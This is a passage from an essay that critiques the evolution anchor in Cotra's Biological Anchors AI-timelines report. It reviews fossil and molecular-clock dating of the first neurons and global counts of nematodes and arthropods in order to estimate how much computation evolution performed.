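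"'Biological Anchors' Is About Bounding, Not Pinpointing, AI Timelines", an essay in Cold Takes' *Most Important Century*, defends this way of reading the report. Sempere also cares about the anchor mostly as a bound. He thinks an error in it should change a reader's timelines by something like 0.1% if they keep careful track of all the hypotheses, and by something like 10% if they move the anchor's entire weight to much later dates. He says the change could be much larger for readers who rely mainly on the upper bound.

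Some readers probably did rely on it. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a 2023 survey by Clarke and McCaffary on whose views people defer to about AI timelines. In that survey, Cotra's report was the second most cited source, after people's own "inside view".

### Where the anchor stands in 2026

Cotra's original median for transformative AI was around 2050. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved to a 35% chance by 2036 and a 60% chance by 2050. Her main reasons, none of which depends on a new estimate of how much computation evolution performed, were that a less capable system might be enough to count as transformative, that training with short horizons looked more promising, and that AI had improved surprisingly fast.

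Scott Alexander returned to the report in February 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He thinks its central claim, that AI would improve as developers used more computation, has held up very well. But he thinks a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer looks plausible, and he attributes most of the error to the report's estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year, while later data from the research group Epoch suggest that efficiency has tripled each year. When John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

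Alexander approves of counting only nematodes and leaving out every other animal as "a rounding error". This is too generous, given how many neurons Ray found in soil arthropods and fish. He also gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, ten thousand times Cotra's figure, without explaining where his number comes from.

An error of that size makes almost no difference to his argument, which is that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. He says the estimates barely change if we keep only the most plausible hypothesis, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days. The three hypotheses that need the least computation have a combined probability of 35%, and adding the medium-horizon hypothesis brings the total to 65%. The median therefore falls in the medium-horizon range whether the evolution anchor is 10^41 or 10^45 FLOP. An error in the nematode estimate mainly affects how much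 probability the forecast gives to very late dates.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, rejects this defence. It argues that averaging several hypotheses helps only if the person producing them has some understanding of the subject. Its author thinks the nematodes are a sign that Cotra lacked it, because computation in individual worms has no bearing on how humans evolved. In a comparison the author admits is hyperbolic, Cotra is like an economist whose most pessimistic growth forecast depends on the return of Christ and whose most optimistic one depends on the arrival of aliens. The two forecasts might cancel out and leave a sensible average, but a prime minister would still have serious doubts about the rest of the economist's work.

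The objection about worms is strong if the tally is meant to measure what it took to produce humans, because most nematodes that ever lived were not our ancestors and it is hard to see what their nervous systems contributed. The objection is weaker if the tally is meant as a ceiling, since including irrelevant animals only raises the ceiling and makes it safer. But Cotra also puts 10% of her probability around 10^41 FLOP, and for that she needs some reason to think the true requirement might be there.

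More recent forecasting work has estimated the required computation in other ways. The AI Futures team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) considers several methods of setting the requirement for AI that can automate coding, based on the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, AI companies' revenue, and how much AI speeds up their software engineers. The team prefers the last method, which estimates how quickly the speed-up is growing and extrapolates until it reaches the level expected of an automated coder. All of these methods start from the performance of existing AI systems, so they don't need a biological comparison.

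The evolution anchor now appears mostly in teaching material. CeSIA's *Forecasting*, an appendix to an AI safety textbook, still presents the nematode calculation and its 10% weight, and compares 10^41 with the roughly 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP Google used to train PaLM. It gives the long-horizon hypothesis 20% and the short-horizon hypothesis 15%, the reverse of Cotra's weights.

The largest training run with a published estimate as of September 2025 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The evolution anchor is about 2 × 10^14 times that, and about 10^18 times the computation used to train AlphaStar. Astral Codex Ten reports Epoch figures in which the computation available for training grows by a factor of 3.6 each year. At that rate, reaching the anchor would take about 26 more years, and companies would have to keep increasing their spending for most of that time. Cotra expected better algorithms to reduce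 the requirement under this hypothesis to about 10^36 FLOP by 2100, still two billion times as much as the 2025 run.

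## Fossils and molecular clocks: when the first neurons appeared

The period T in the formula begins with the first neurons, but nobody has found fossils of them. Cotra starts the period 600 million years ago, Shulman and Bostrom start it a billion years ago, and Ray's two estimates of neuron-years start 470 and 540 million years ago.

A fossil of an animal with a nervous system gives a latest possible date for the first neurons, because neurons must be at least as old as the animal. A molecular clock uses the differences between two lineages' genes to estimate when they split. Neither method dates neurons directly, so researchers also have to work out which ancestors had them.

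The evidence comes from four geological periods: the Tonian (1,000 to 720 million years ago), the Cryogenian (720 to 635), the Ediacaran (635 to 538) and the Cambrian (from 538). The Cryogenian included two severe worldwide glaciations.

### What the fossils establish

A few Cambrian fossils preserve nervous tissue. Neuroscience News' *Single Nerve Cord Revealed as Ancestor of Ecdysozoan Nervous Systems* (2025) reports a nerve cord along the trunk of worms that lived about 535 million years ago. A nerve cord is already an elaborate structure, so the first neurons must be older.

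For earlier dates, palaeontologists infer a nervous system from the kind of animal or from its behaviour. *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa* (Carlisle, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reviews the main candidates. *Auroralumina attenboroughii*, which lived at least 561 million years ago, was a cnidarian, the group that includes jellyfish, corals and sea anemones. Living cnidarians have neurons, so it probably had them too. Burrows from 565 million years ago may be the earliest sign of an animal moving under its own power. An animal that burrows probably has nerves and muscles, but a burrow preserves neither, and researchers disagree about whether the burrowers belonged to any group that survives today.

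The oldest definite animal fossil, *Charnia masoni*, is about 574 million years old. On the interpretation that Carlisle and colleagues accept, it had neither muscles nor a nervous system, so it is not evidence that neurons existed by then. Neurons may still have existed at that time in other animals that left no fossils.

Fossils tend to give dates that are too recent. *The evolution of reproduction in Ediacaran–Cambrian metazoans* (2025) notes that body fossils usually record a group only after it has become fairly abundant and distinctive. The fossil date of about 560 million years ago is therefore the latest that neurons could have appeared, and only molecular clocks can suggest how much earlier they arose.

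### How a molecular clock works

Suppose fossils show that two lineages split 100 million years ago, and a stretch of their DNA now differs at 5% of its positions. If the same stretch differs at 30% of positions in another pair of lineages and changed at the same rate, that pair split about 600 million years ago (ignoring positions that changed more than once). If it changed twice as fast, the pair split about 300 million years ago. DNA differences alone don't show whether the change was fast over a short time or slow over a long time.

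The earliest studies of animal origins often used a strict clock, which assumes the same rate of genetic change in every lineage, and some dated the origin of animals to more than 900 million years ago. Newer relaxed clocks let the rate vary between branches. One version assumes that a lineage's rate resembles its parent's, and another gives each branch an independent rate. Carlisle and colleagues tried both versions with eight possible family trees, and their estimated dates hardly changed.

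Some critics think that even relaxed clocks fail if early animals, especially arthropods, diversified in an extraordinary burst. Carlisle and colleagues reply that fossils and clocks agree for arthropods. Fossils date their origin to 550 million years ago or later, and clocks date it to between 545 and 589 million years ago. This is reassuring, but the clock range spans more than 40 million years, so the agreement is a weak test.

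Calibration matters much more than the choice of rate model. Researchers calibrate the clock by setting a youngest and an oldest allowed date for some of the splits in the tree. The youngest date comes from a group's oldest fossil, since the group must be at least that old. For the oldest date, they look for rocks that should have preserved the group but contain no trace of it, and infer that it had probably not evolved yet. In 2005, Peterson and Butterfield were already complaining in *Origin of the Eumetazoa* that dates varied conspicuously with the algorithm and calibration points used.

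### An Ediacaran origin or a much older one

Carlisle and colleagues date the last common ancestor of all living animals to between 613 and 593 million years ago, early in the Ediacaran. They set a maximum age of 609 million years but allow a small probability that the ancestor is older. They base this maximum on the Lantian Biota in China, where the rocks preserve many algae in fine detail but no convincing animals.

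This calibration largely determines the answer. In one of the main analyses, the allowed dates and the shape of the tree confined the common ancestor to between 610 and 588 million years ago before any DNA was included. Adding the DNA narrowed this to between 599 and 590 million. A date of 700 million years ago was practically impossible under these constraints.

In *Re-evaluating molecular clock maximum age calibrations revives pre-Ediacaran divergence estimates for animals*, Lole Durbin, Anttila and colleagues (2026) kept the youngest allowed dates from that study but changed the oldest allowed date for animals. The table compares the results, in millions of years ago. The first row is from Carlisle and colleagues, and the rest are from Lole Durbin and colleagues. Bilaterians are the group that includes insects, worms and vertebrates.

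| Rocks that set the oldest allowed date | Oldest allowed date | Ancestor of all living animals | Ancestor of cnidarians and bilaterians | Ancestor of bilaterians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lantian, China | 609 | 613–593 | 591–578 | 582–569 |
| Chuar, United States | 751 | 773–719 | 735–683 | 693–642 |
| Svanbergfjellet, Svalbard | 791 | 811–732 | 766–693 | 715–649 |
| Bitter Springs, Australia | 830 | 844–737 | 793–697 | 734–651 |
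| Lakhanda, Siberia | 1,000 | 904–724 | 839–689 | 760–650 |

The estimates closely follow the oldest allowed date until that limit reaches about a billion years ago, and moving it further back barely changes them. Setting the limit at 2,300 million years ago, before which there was too little oxygen for animals, gave almost the same dates as setting it from the Siberian rocks. The DNA and the other calibrations are therefore evidence against an origin much earlier than 900 million years ago, but they don't help much in choosing between 600 and 800 million.

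The narrow intervals of the younger timetable are also misleading. As Lole Durbin and colleagues moved the oldest allowed date closer to the first fossils, the margin of error for the age of the ancestor of all living animals fell from about 90 million years to 3 million, without any new evidence about animals.

Their main argument against an Ediacaran calibration is that a well-preserved fossil deposit can lack animals even if animals were alive when it formed. Carlisle and colleagues had used the Weng'an Biota, a Chinese deposit about 587 million years old, to set the oldest allowed date for cnidarians and bilaterians. The absence of these animals seemed meaningful because phosphate preserved the Weng'an fossils in extremely fine detail, and similar Cambrian deposits contain animal embryos. The Kheseen Biota, a microfossil deposit in Mongolia, has the same kind of preservation and ten of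 the same species, and it also contains no definite animals. But it formed between about 550 and 526 million years ago, when animals were certainly alive, so the absence of cnidarians and bilaterians from Weng'an doesn't show that they hadn't evolved.

Lantian has a similar problem. The Miaohe Biota, a later Chinese deposit with comparable preservation, is about 551 million years old and contains algae but nothing that is clearly an animal, even though animals were living elsewhere in South China at around that time. The University of Oxford's *Spectacular fossil treasure trove pushes back origins of complex animals* (2026) describes a site in Yunnan with more than 700 fossils from 554 to 539 million years ago, including many complex animals.

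These comparisons are a good reason to drop the Ediacaran calibrations, but they don't show that animals are older. The Tonian calibration that replaces them also relies on an absence of animal fossils. Lole Durbin and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest giving a Tonian calibration a 30% chance of being wrong instead of the usual 2.5%. They favour an origin of animals about 800 to 700 million years ago.

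The most important evidence for early animals is chemical. Cryogenian rocks at least 650 million years old contain traces of fatty molecules that resemble those made by demosponges, the largest group of living sponges. If sponges made them, the Ediacaran timetable is wrong. Carlisle and colleagues doubt this evidence. Algae and changes within the rock can produce small amounts of some of these molecules, but Lole Durbin and colleagues think the quantities and combination found now point to sponges, and they describe this view as an emerging consensus.

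The younger timetable still has support. *Independent origins of spicules reconcile paleontological and molecular evidence of sponge evolutionary history* (2026), published several months before the Mongolian comparison, dates the ancestor of living animals to between 617 and 606 million years ago. It seems best to keep both timetables when estimating total neural computation.

### Why Cotra's split is the wrong event

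Cotra dates nervous systems from the split between animals and other eukaryotes. The closest living relatives of animals are generally thought to be choanoflagellates, which are single-celled or live in simple colonies and have no neurons. The ancestors of animals presumably had none either when the two lineages separated. Animal neurons therefore appeared no earlier than the split, and they may have appeared much later.

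Cotra's figure of 600 million years, which she attributes to TimeTree, doesn't fit this split well. The split must be older than the last common ancestor of all living animals. A date of 600 million years would put it at most a few million years before that ancestor on the younger timetable, and after that ancestor on the older one, which is impossible. But 600 million years is a reasonable date for the first neurons if the younger timetable is right, so Cotra seems to have attached the figure to the wrong event.

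A better date requires knowing which early animals had neurons. Comb jellies (gelatinous marine predators that swim with rows of beating hairs), cnidarians and bilaterians have neurons, but sponges and placozoans (microscopic flat animals) do not.

If sponges branched off first, the simplest history is that neurons evolved once, after sponges split from the other animals, and that placozoans later lost them. If comb jellies branched off first, there are two main possibilities. Either the ancestor of all living animals had neurons, which sponges and placozoans later lost, or neurons evolved twice, once in comb jellies and once in the lineage leading to cnidarians and bilaterians.

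### Comb jellies or sponges

Most zoologists thought sponges were the first animals to branch off until 2008, when Casey Dunn and colleagues compared genes from 77 organisms and found that comb jellies had branched off earlier. Researchers have argued about it ever since. According to Scientific American's *What were the first animals?* (2026), the question is hard because the only useful genetic changes happened after the first lineage branched off and before the second did, perhaps a period of less than five million years. About 600 million years of later changes have obscured them.

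*Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz, Haddock and colleagues, 2023) compares which genes sit together on the same chromosome instead of comparing DNA letter by letter. Sometimes two chromosomes fuse and their genes then mix. Later rearrangements are very unlikely to separate the two sets of genes again, just as more shuffling is very unlikely to separate a red pack of cards from a blue one. Animals that share such a mixture therefore probably inherited it from a common ancestor.

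Researchers found seven sets of genes that are on separate chromosomes in comb jellies and in single-celled relatives of animals, but share a chromosome in sponges, cnidarians and bilaterians. In four of the seven, the genes had also mixed together along the shared chromosome. They found no gene arrangements that supported sponges as the first group to branch off from other animals.

Copley (2025), in *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, objects to how they ruled out chance. Their test shuffled the genes of every species independently, although sponges and cnidarians have similar chromosomes because they are related. To show the problem, Copley added an exact copy of one species to a dataset. Shuffling every species independently then made the real gene groups look more significant, although the copy added no information.

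With a stricter test, he could confirm only two of the fusions using one single-celled relative and three using another. The two he confirmed with both show little mixing in sponges, so they are not the nearly irreversible kind. This weakens the case for comb jellies considerably but isn't evidence for sponges.

Steenwyk and King (2025) made the most prominent recent case for sponges in *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*. They ran 785 tests on new and published data and cautiously favored sponges. Dunn and colleagues then found errors in the analysis, and *Science* retracted the paper in February 2026 at its authors' request. Thorp (2026), in *Retraction of Research Article*, explains that the dataset had unequal numbers of sponges and comb jellies, which biased one of the scores, and that the software mishandled part of the analysis. Dunn told *Nature*,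 in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*, that the corrected data strongly support comb jellies.

Some evidence still favors sponges as the first branch of the animal tree. *Exploring genome gene content and morphological analysis to test recalcitrant nodes in the animal phylogeny* (2023) compared which genes each animal has and found strong statistical support for this placement. Comb jellies currently look somewhat more likely, but *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life* (2026) describes the debate as no closer to an end than when it began.

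### One origin or two

If comb jellies did branch off first, the structure of their nervous system might show whether neurons evolved twice. In *Syncytial nerve net in a ctenophore adds insights on the evolution of nervous systems*, Burkhardt, Colgren and colleagues (2023) used electron microscopy to reconstruct part of the nerve net of a young comb jelly, *Mnemiopsis leidyi*. The five nerve-net neurons in their main sample were fused within one continuous membrane. The researchers found no synapses between these neurons, although the net receives signals through synapses from sensory cells and sends them to the cells that drive swimming.

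The fused nerve net of comb jellies is very different from the nerve nets of most other animals, which might suggest that it evolved separately. *Syncytial nets vs. chemical signaling* (2023) lists other differences, including synapses with an unusual structure, signalling molecules found only in comb jellies, and a lack of several transmitters that cnidarians and bilaterians share. It argues that comb jelly neurons evolved independently, but adds that the fused net is probably a later specialisation. If so, we can learn little about the first neurons from the fusion.

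More than half a billion years of separate evolution could also have made neurons with a single origin look this different. Burkhardt and colleagues leave open whether neurons have a single origin. They studied one species at an early stage of life, and do not know whether its adults or other comb jelly species have the same fused net.

### How much the date changes the tally

These questions have little effect on the total amount of computation. Cnidarians and bilaterians both have neurons, and their common ancestor very probably did too. If sponges branched off first, or if neurons evolved twice, the neurons in our lineage probably appeared between the ancestor of all living animals and this later ancestor. The table's estimates place those two ancestors about 20 to 50 million years apart, so starting from one instead of the other changes the length of the period of neural computation by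 3 to 6%.

If neurons evolved once, before comb jellies branched off, they could be somewhat older than the ancestor of all living animals, because they might have appeared at any time after the split from choanoflagellates. If they evolved twice, comb jellies may have had neurons before our own lineage did, and a count of the whole biosphere would include those neurons while a count of only our ancestral populations would not.

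The choice between timetables has a larger effect, but still a small one. Starting 800 million years ago instead of 550 million makes the period longer by a factor of 800 ÷ 550, or about 1.5. With Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s for all animals:

550 million years: 1.7 × 10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 1.7 × 10^41 FLOP

800 million years: 2.5 × 10^16 seconds × 10^25 FLOP/s = 2.5 × 10^41 FLOP

Moving the start date from the Cambrian nerve cords, 535 million years ago, to the oldest date in the table, 904 million years ago, changes the total by a factor of only 1.7. Cotra's rounding has a slightly larger effect, because it cuts her period by nearly half. The date is still by far the best-known factor in the calculation, since the choice of neuron model alone can change the answer by ten orders of magnitude.

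The calculation above assumes the same average population for either start date, but nervous systems may have become numerous long after they first appeared. If neurons appeared 800 million years ago but animals were only 1% as numerous until 550 million years ago, the extra 250 million years would add less than half a percent to the total. If the older date is right, animals also had to survive the Cryogenian glaciations, perhaps in isolated refuges, which makes a large and constant population hard to believe.

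A lack of fossils is not good evidence that early animals were rare, however. Lole Durbin and colleagues think that seas with little oxygen or food would have favoured small, thin bodies. They compare the earliest animals to nematodes, which are abundant today in low-oxygen parts of the ocean. Nematodes have an especially poor marine fossil record, and their oldest known fossils come from a land deposit in Scotland, so enormous numbers of worms could have lived in early seas without leaving fossils.

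The first animals in the tally could not have been nematodes, though. Nematodes are moulting animals, a group that Carlisle and colleagues date to no earlier than about 574 million years ago. If that date is right, Cotra's 10^21 worms must stand for some other small animal during at least the first 26 million years of her period.

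## Field counts: how many small animals live now, and how many lived in the past

Moving the start date changes the total by less than a factor of two. The standing population is harder to estimate, because it has to be averaged over the whole history of nervous systems. Cotra takes the number of nematodes alive today, 10^21, and assumes that the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has always been similar. Either the current count or the assumption about the past could be wrong.

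### How to count the animals in the world's soil

Ecologists count the animals in small samples and scale up. They push a tube into the ground, pull out a core of soil and separate the animals from it. Nematodes wriggle out of wet soil and sink to the bottom of a funnel of water. To collect mites and insects, researchers can put the soil under a lamp, and the animals crawl down away from the heat and fall into a jar. The researchers then count the animals under a microscope.

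Researchers then average the densities for each kind of habitat and multiply by its area. Boreal forest, for example, has about 200,000 arthropods per square metre of soil. It covers roughly 15 million square kilometres, or 1.5 × 10^13 square metres, so it has about 3 × 10^18 soil arthropods. Researchers add up the totals for all habitats to get a figure for the world.

The samples are tiny compared with the area they represent. According to *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022), that year's ant census scaled up from a little over 26,800 square metres of leaf litter, about the area of four football pitches. Each square metre therefore stood for about five billion others.

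### Nematodes

The largest nematode census is *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019), by van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues. They gathered 6,759 soil samples from every continent, all representing the top 15 centimetres, whose nematodes had been identified and counted. Averaging samples from the same square kilometre gave them 1,915 locations. They excluded 39 in Antarctica because the global maps they needed had poor coverage there.

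The researchers matched the remaining locations to 73 global maps of climate, soil, vegetation and other conditions, rather than using one average for each habitat. They tried 405 statistical models and used the best one to predict the density of nematodes in every square kilometre of land. The predictions add up to 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes, plus or minus 0.64 × 10^20.

Nematodes were most common in cold places. The median was 2,329 per 100 grams of dry soil in tundra and 2,159 in boreal forest, but only 81 in hot deserts. Tundra and boreal forest together have 38.7% of the world's soil nematodes.

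The total averages about three million worms per square metre of land, which is consistent with the "several million" in the older source that Ray used. Her own estimate from 12 sites, 3 × 10^20 for all the world's soil, was also close to the total. The soil figure now seems unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

The published margin of 15% is too narrow to cover all the possible errors. When van den Hoogen and colleagues tested the model on locations they had held back, it explained only 43% of the variation in density. Local errors partly cancel out in a global total, but worms missed during extraction make the total too low, and in some samples the method recovers less than half of them. Doubling the total to allow for this, and adding some for deeper soil, gives a reasonable upper figure of about 10^21.

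Nobody has done a comparable study of the sea floor. On Eukaryote Writes Blog, Ray estimated the number of small bottom-dwelling animals by combining a review of their density at different depths with figures for the area of sea floor at each depth. She got 9 × 10^19 animals, mostly nematodes, or an average of about 250,000 per square metre. Her upper estimate assumed five million per square metre, which would give 1.8 × 10^21 animals.

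These figures differ by a factor of 20, and whether most nematodes live on land or in the sea depends on which is right. According to Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Estimating the global biomass*, researchers usually combine independent estimates of this kind by taking their geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. Here it gives 4 × 10^20. The lower figure deserves more trust, though, because it comes from 128 studies and the higher one from a vague remark whose original source Ray couldn't find.

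Adding the land and sea counts gives about 8 × 10^20 nematodes, with a range from 5 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21. Cotra's estimate of 10^21 is well within that range.

### Mites, springtails and insects

*The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues, 2023) estimates that the world's soil has 10^19 arthropods, with a range from 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19. The estimate uses about 7,000 measurements from around 500 sites, averaging the densities within each type of habitat and multiplying by that habitat's area. The range comes from adding up all the low ends of the separate estimates and all the high ends, as if every error went in the same direction, so it is wider than random sampling error alone would justify.

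Their total matches Sabrosky's 1952 figure for insects, but mites and springtails make up more than 95% of it. Even if all the rest were insects, the soil would have only 5 × 10^17 of them, a twentieth of the number Shulman and Bostrom used. The new data therefore support Ray's guess that only a small share of these animals are larger insects.

Rosenberg and colleagues estimate that 5 × 10^16 ants live on or in the ground, with a range from 10^16 to 9 × 10^16. The ant census described by Fayle and Klimes produced a similar range, 10^16 to 6 × 10^16, using different corrections.

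Flying insects and animals living on plants are much less well known. Only about 60 of the 500 sites have data on them, and the researchers found just two usable studies of whole communities living in the trees of tropical forests. They estimate the dry mass of all arthropods above ground at 50 million tonnes, and think it could reach 200 million. If these animals average 0.84 milligrams each, as the researchers found for soil ants, there would be about 6 × 10^16 of them, or 2.4 × 10^17 at the high end.

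That is at most a few percent of the arthropods in soil, but an ant has about forty times as many neurons as Ray assumes for a springtail. If the high figure is right and these animals have brains like an ant's, they have about as many neurons as all the mites and springtails combined.

The new census also raises the estimated share of land animals that are nematodes. With 4.4 × 10^20 nematodes and 10^19 arthropods, the share is about 98%, unless other tiny soil animals, such as rotifers, are much more common than arthropods. Van den Hoogen and colleagues repeat a 1994 estimate of four-fifths.

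### Copepods, fish and the rest

In the open sea, the count depends heavily on the size of the holes in the net. Ray started with surveys that imply 1.2 × 10^18 copepods and other animals of similar size. She then found a study in which nets with 0.2-millimetre holes caught only 7% of the small animals in the water. Most that escaped were young copepods or belonged to a very small type. Dividing by 7% would raise the count to 1.6 × 10^19, but she uses 8 × 10^18 and doesn't explain the difference in her text. A figure near 10^19 seems reasonable.

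*What's alive right now*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also lists 10^19 marine arthropods in a table of round numbers. It lists 10^15 fish, which is between the 2 × 10^14 and 3 × 10^16 that follow from Ray's two assumptions about fish size.

Estimates of total mass offer another check on such counts. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates the mass of every kingdom of life. Its estimate for soil nematodes is a third of the 2019 figure, and the one for land arthropods has a fifteenfold uncertainty. Rosenberg and colleagues, who include two of the same researchers, have since narrowed the arthropod range to a factor of five.

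A good estimate of total mass doesn't guarantee a good count, or the reverse. Two recent studies agree that there are 2 or 3 × 10^18 springtails, but their estimates of total springtail mass differ by a factor of four because they assume different body sizes. This is a reason for caution about methods that start from animal mass, such as the Median Group's.

Cotra took her range for nematodes from *How many wild animals are there?* on the website Reducing Suffering. Its author, Brian Tomasik, calls his numbers his "own amateur estimates" and directs readers to Bar-On and colleagues for expert ones. Wild Animal Initiative notes that another article's figures differ from his by a factor of ten for some groups. The table compares his ranges with those from the newer censuses and from Ray.

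| Group | Central estimate | Range | Tomasik's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soil nematodes | 4.4 × 10^20 | 4 × 10^20 to 10^21 | |
| Sea-floor nematodes | 4 × 10^20 | 9 × 10^19 to 1.8 × 10^21 | |
| All nematodes | 8 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^21 | 10^20 to 10^22 |
| Soil arthropods | 10^19 | 5 × 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 | at least 10^18 for all land arthropods |
| Ground-living ants | 5 × 10^16 | 10^16 to 9 × 10^16 | |
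| Arthropods above ground | 6 × 10^16 | 2 × 10^16 to 2.4 × 10^17 | |
| Copepods and similar plankton | 10^19 | 10^18 to 2 × 10^19 | at least 10^18 for all marine arthropods |
| Fish | 10^15 | 2 × 10^14 to 3 × 10^16 | at least 10^13 for all marine vertebrates |
| Wild birds | 3 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^11 to 4 × 10^11 | 10^11 to 10^14 for all land vertebrates |

Tomasik's list holds up well, partly because he made few precise claims. The newer work rules out most of his upper range for nematodes.

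### What the counts miss

Most of the known gaps make the totals too low. Van den Hoogen and colleagues sampled the top 15 centimetres of soil because that layer is the most biologically active, but nematodes live below it too. They also left out leaf litter, which has many nematodes in tropical forests. Ray's allowance for deeper nematodes was a guess, and she left out those that live inside other animals, for which there seems to be no good global count.

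Standard surveys can also overlook whole groups. The review *Terrestrial crustaceans (Arthropoda, Crustacea)* reports 54,400 to 93,600 copepods per square metre in the soil of one wet forest in British Columbia. The same forest had 34,800 to 140,300 springtails per square metre. Two German beech forests had fewer than 4,000 copepods per square metre, so the Canadian forest may be unusual, but few people have looked for copepods in forest soil.

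Seasonal sampling has the opposite effect and tends to make estimates too high. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that ecologists tend to sample arthropods when they are abundant, but a total needs an average over the whole year. Their sampling sites are also concentrated in rich countries, and they have little data from deserts or on the smallest arthropods in cropland.

Much of the soil in tundra and boreal forest freezes for part of the year, and a frozen nematode is alive but presumably does very little neural computation. If the nematodes there are active for half the year, multiplying the number of all soil nematodes by a constant rate per worm overstates their total computation by almost a quarter.

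*The sizes of life* (2023) gives a better sense of the overall uncertainty than the margins in any single census. Its 95% confidence bounds on the total mass of organisms weighing up to about 10 grams, including microbes and plants as well as animals, span two orders of magnitude. That range seems too wide for soil nematodes, since thousands of samples agree with older counts, but about right for animals of the deep sea floor.

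### When today's habitats appeared

About half of the nematodes in the table and nearly half of the arthropods live in habitats that did not exist when the first neurons evolved. Fossil spores show that small plants resembling mosses or liverworts grew on land by about 470 million years ago. Before then, microbes covered some of the ground, but the land had little of the dead plant matter that supports today's soil animals.

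The Scottish deposit with the oldest known nematode fossils is about 410 million years old. It also contains early mites and springtails, so the main groups of small soil animals were on land by then. The first known forests grew between about 390 and 385 million years ago, and their roots and litter built deeper soils. Ray cites genetic evidence suggesting that insects appeared at about the same time as land plants, but they did not diversify quickly.

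Animals have lived on the sea floor since before the Cambrian, but much of the deep ocean probably had too little oxygen for most animals until some time between 540 and 400 million years ago. Researchers disagree about when that changed. Some nematodes now thrive with very little oxygen, so nematodes may have lived on the deep sea floor even then.

The history of open-sea plankton is even less clear. Microscopic algae are older than animals, and fossil fragments from about 500 million years ago include crustacean mouthparts that resemble those of copepods. But nobody knows when copepods became as numerous as they are today. Diatoms, an important food for them, spread only within about the last 200 million years.

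### Starting the land animals later

These dates make Cotra's assumption of a constant population look badly wrong for the first third of her period, but the effect on the total is small. Suppose soil nematodes existed at today's numbers for only the last 400 million years, while sea-floor nematodes existed at today's numbers for all 600 million. With Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s per worm and the lower sea-floor count, the calculation is:

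Land: 4.4 × 10^20 worms × 1.26 × 10^16 seconds × 10^4 FLOP/s = 5.6 × 10^40 FLOP

Sea: 9 × 10^19 worms × 1.89 × 10^16 seconds × 10^4 FLOP/s = 1.7 × 10^40 FLOP

The total is 7.3 × 10^40 FLOP. If land worms had existed for the whole 600 million years, it would be 1.0 × 10^41. The table repeats this calculation for the other sea-floor counts.

| Sea-floor nematodes | Total with land worms for 600 million years | Total with land worms for 400 million years | Reduction |
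|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^19 | 1.0 × 10^41 FLOP | 7.3 × 10^40 FLOP | 28% |
| 4 × 10^20 | 1.6 × 10^41 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^41 FLOP | 17% |
| 1.8 × 10^21 | 4.2 × 10^41 FLOP | 4.0 × 10^41 FLOP | 7% |

Removing land animals from the first 200 million years reduces the total by at most a third, even if every animal lived on land, because the remaining 400 million years are two-thirds of the period. Uncertainty about how many worms live on the sea floor today changes the total by much more.

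This problem could affect Shulman and Bostrom's estimate more because it starts a billion years ago. But even if all 10^25 neurons in their estimate had existed for only the last 400 million years, the total would fall by 60%, less than half an order of magnitude.

Cotra's total would fall by a factor of ten only if the average population over the past 600 million years were a tenth of today's. This would be true if, for example, there had been almost no animals until 60 million years ago and as many as today ever since. Fossils rule this out for most groups, since forests, insects, fish and crowded sea floors are all far older.

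### Mass extinctions and food

Mass extinctions make even less difference. The worst one, about 252 million years ago, probably killed more than 80% of marine species. The number of animals need not have fallen by as much for long, because the surviving species could multiply once there was food. Even if each of the five largest mass extinctions cut the number of animals by 90% for ten million years, total computation would fall by the equivalent of 45 million years, or 7.5%.

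Slower changes in the food supply could matter more. Land plants now produce about half of all new organic matter, so before they evolved there may have been much less to eat. Some palaeontologists infer that the seas also became more productive over the past 500 million years, because younger rocks tend to have thicker beds of shells, and many of the animals in them were larger and probably needed more energy. It is hard to draw conclusions about worms from this, because they left hardly any fossils and any extra food might have gone mostly to larger animals.

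Ray's high estimate of neuron-years relies on a chart of past carbon in plants and animals. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog, the chart seems to combine evidence about evolution and extinctions with a climate model. Her total implies an average of about 1.3 × 10^24 neurons alive at any one time since the Cambrian, slightly more than the corrected upper figure for today. This gives some support to the idea that the present is typical, though the chart seems to rely partly on climate modeling rather than on counts of animals.

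In the 2019 nematode census, the amount of organic carbon in the soil affected the number of nematodes worldwide far more than climate did. Cold places have many nematodes mainly because dead plants decay slowly there and carbon builds up. Warm tropical peatlands also have many. Tundra and boreal forest like today's would have been scarce in the warmest periods of the past. But the swamp forests that became coal about 300 million years ago must have had enormous amounts of organic matter, and if the modern relationship held, they could have supported dense nematode populations.

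Past populations could also have been larger than today's. Food limits how much larger, though the age of the habitats does not. Van den Hoogen and colleagues estimate that nematodes breathe out about 2.2% of the carbon that soils release. If nematodes consumed the entire food supply of today's soil, and each used as much energy as it does now, there could be about 45 times as many. But that would leave no food for the bacteria and fungi that do most of the decomposition, and many nematodes eat those microbes, so a long-term average even ten times higher than today's is hard to believe.

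Cotra's assumption therefore holds as a rough approximation, though for the first 200 million years of her period it is little more than a guess. Suppose sea-floor animals were a tenth as common as now until the Cambrian and half as common from then until 400 million years ago, and that no animals lived on land before that date. The central estimates for nematodes would then give an average population of about 6 × 10^20, only a quarter below today's 8 × 10^20.

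## Wiring diagrams and recordings: how much one small animal computes

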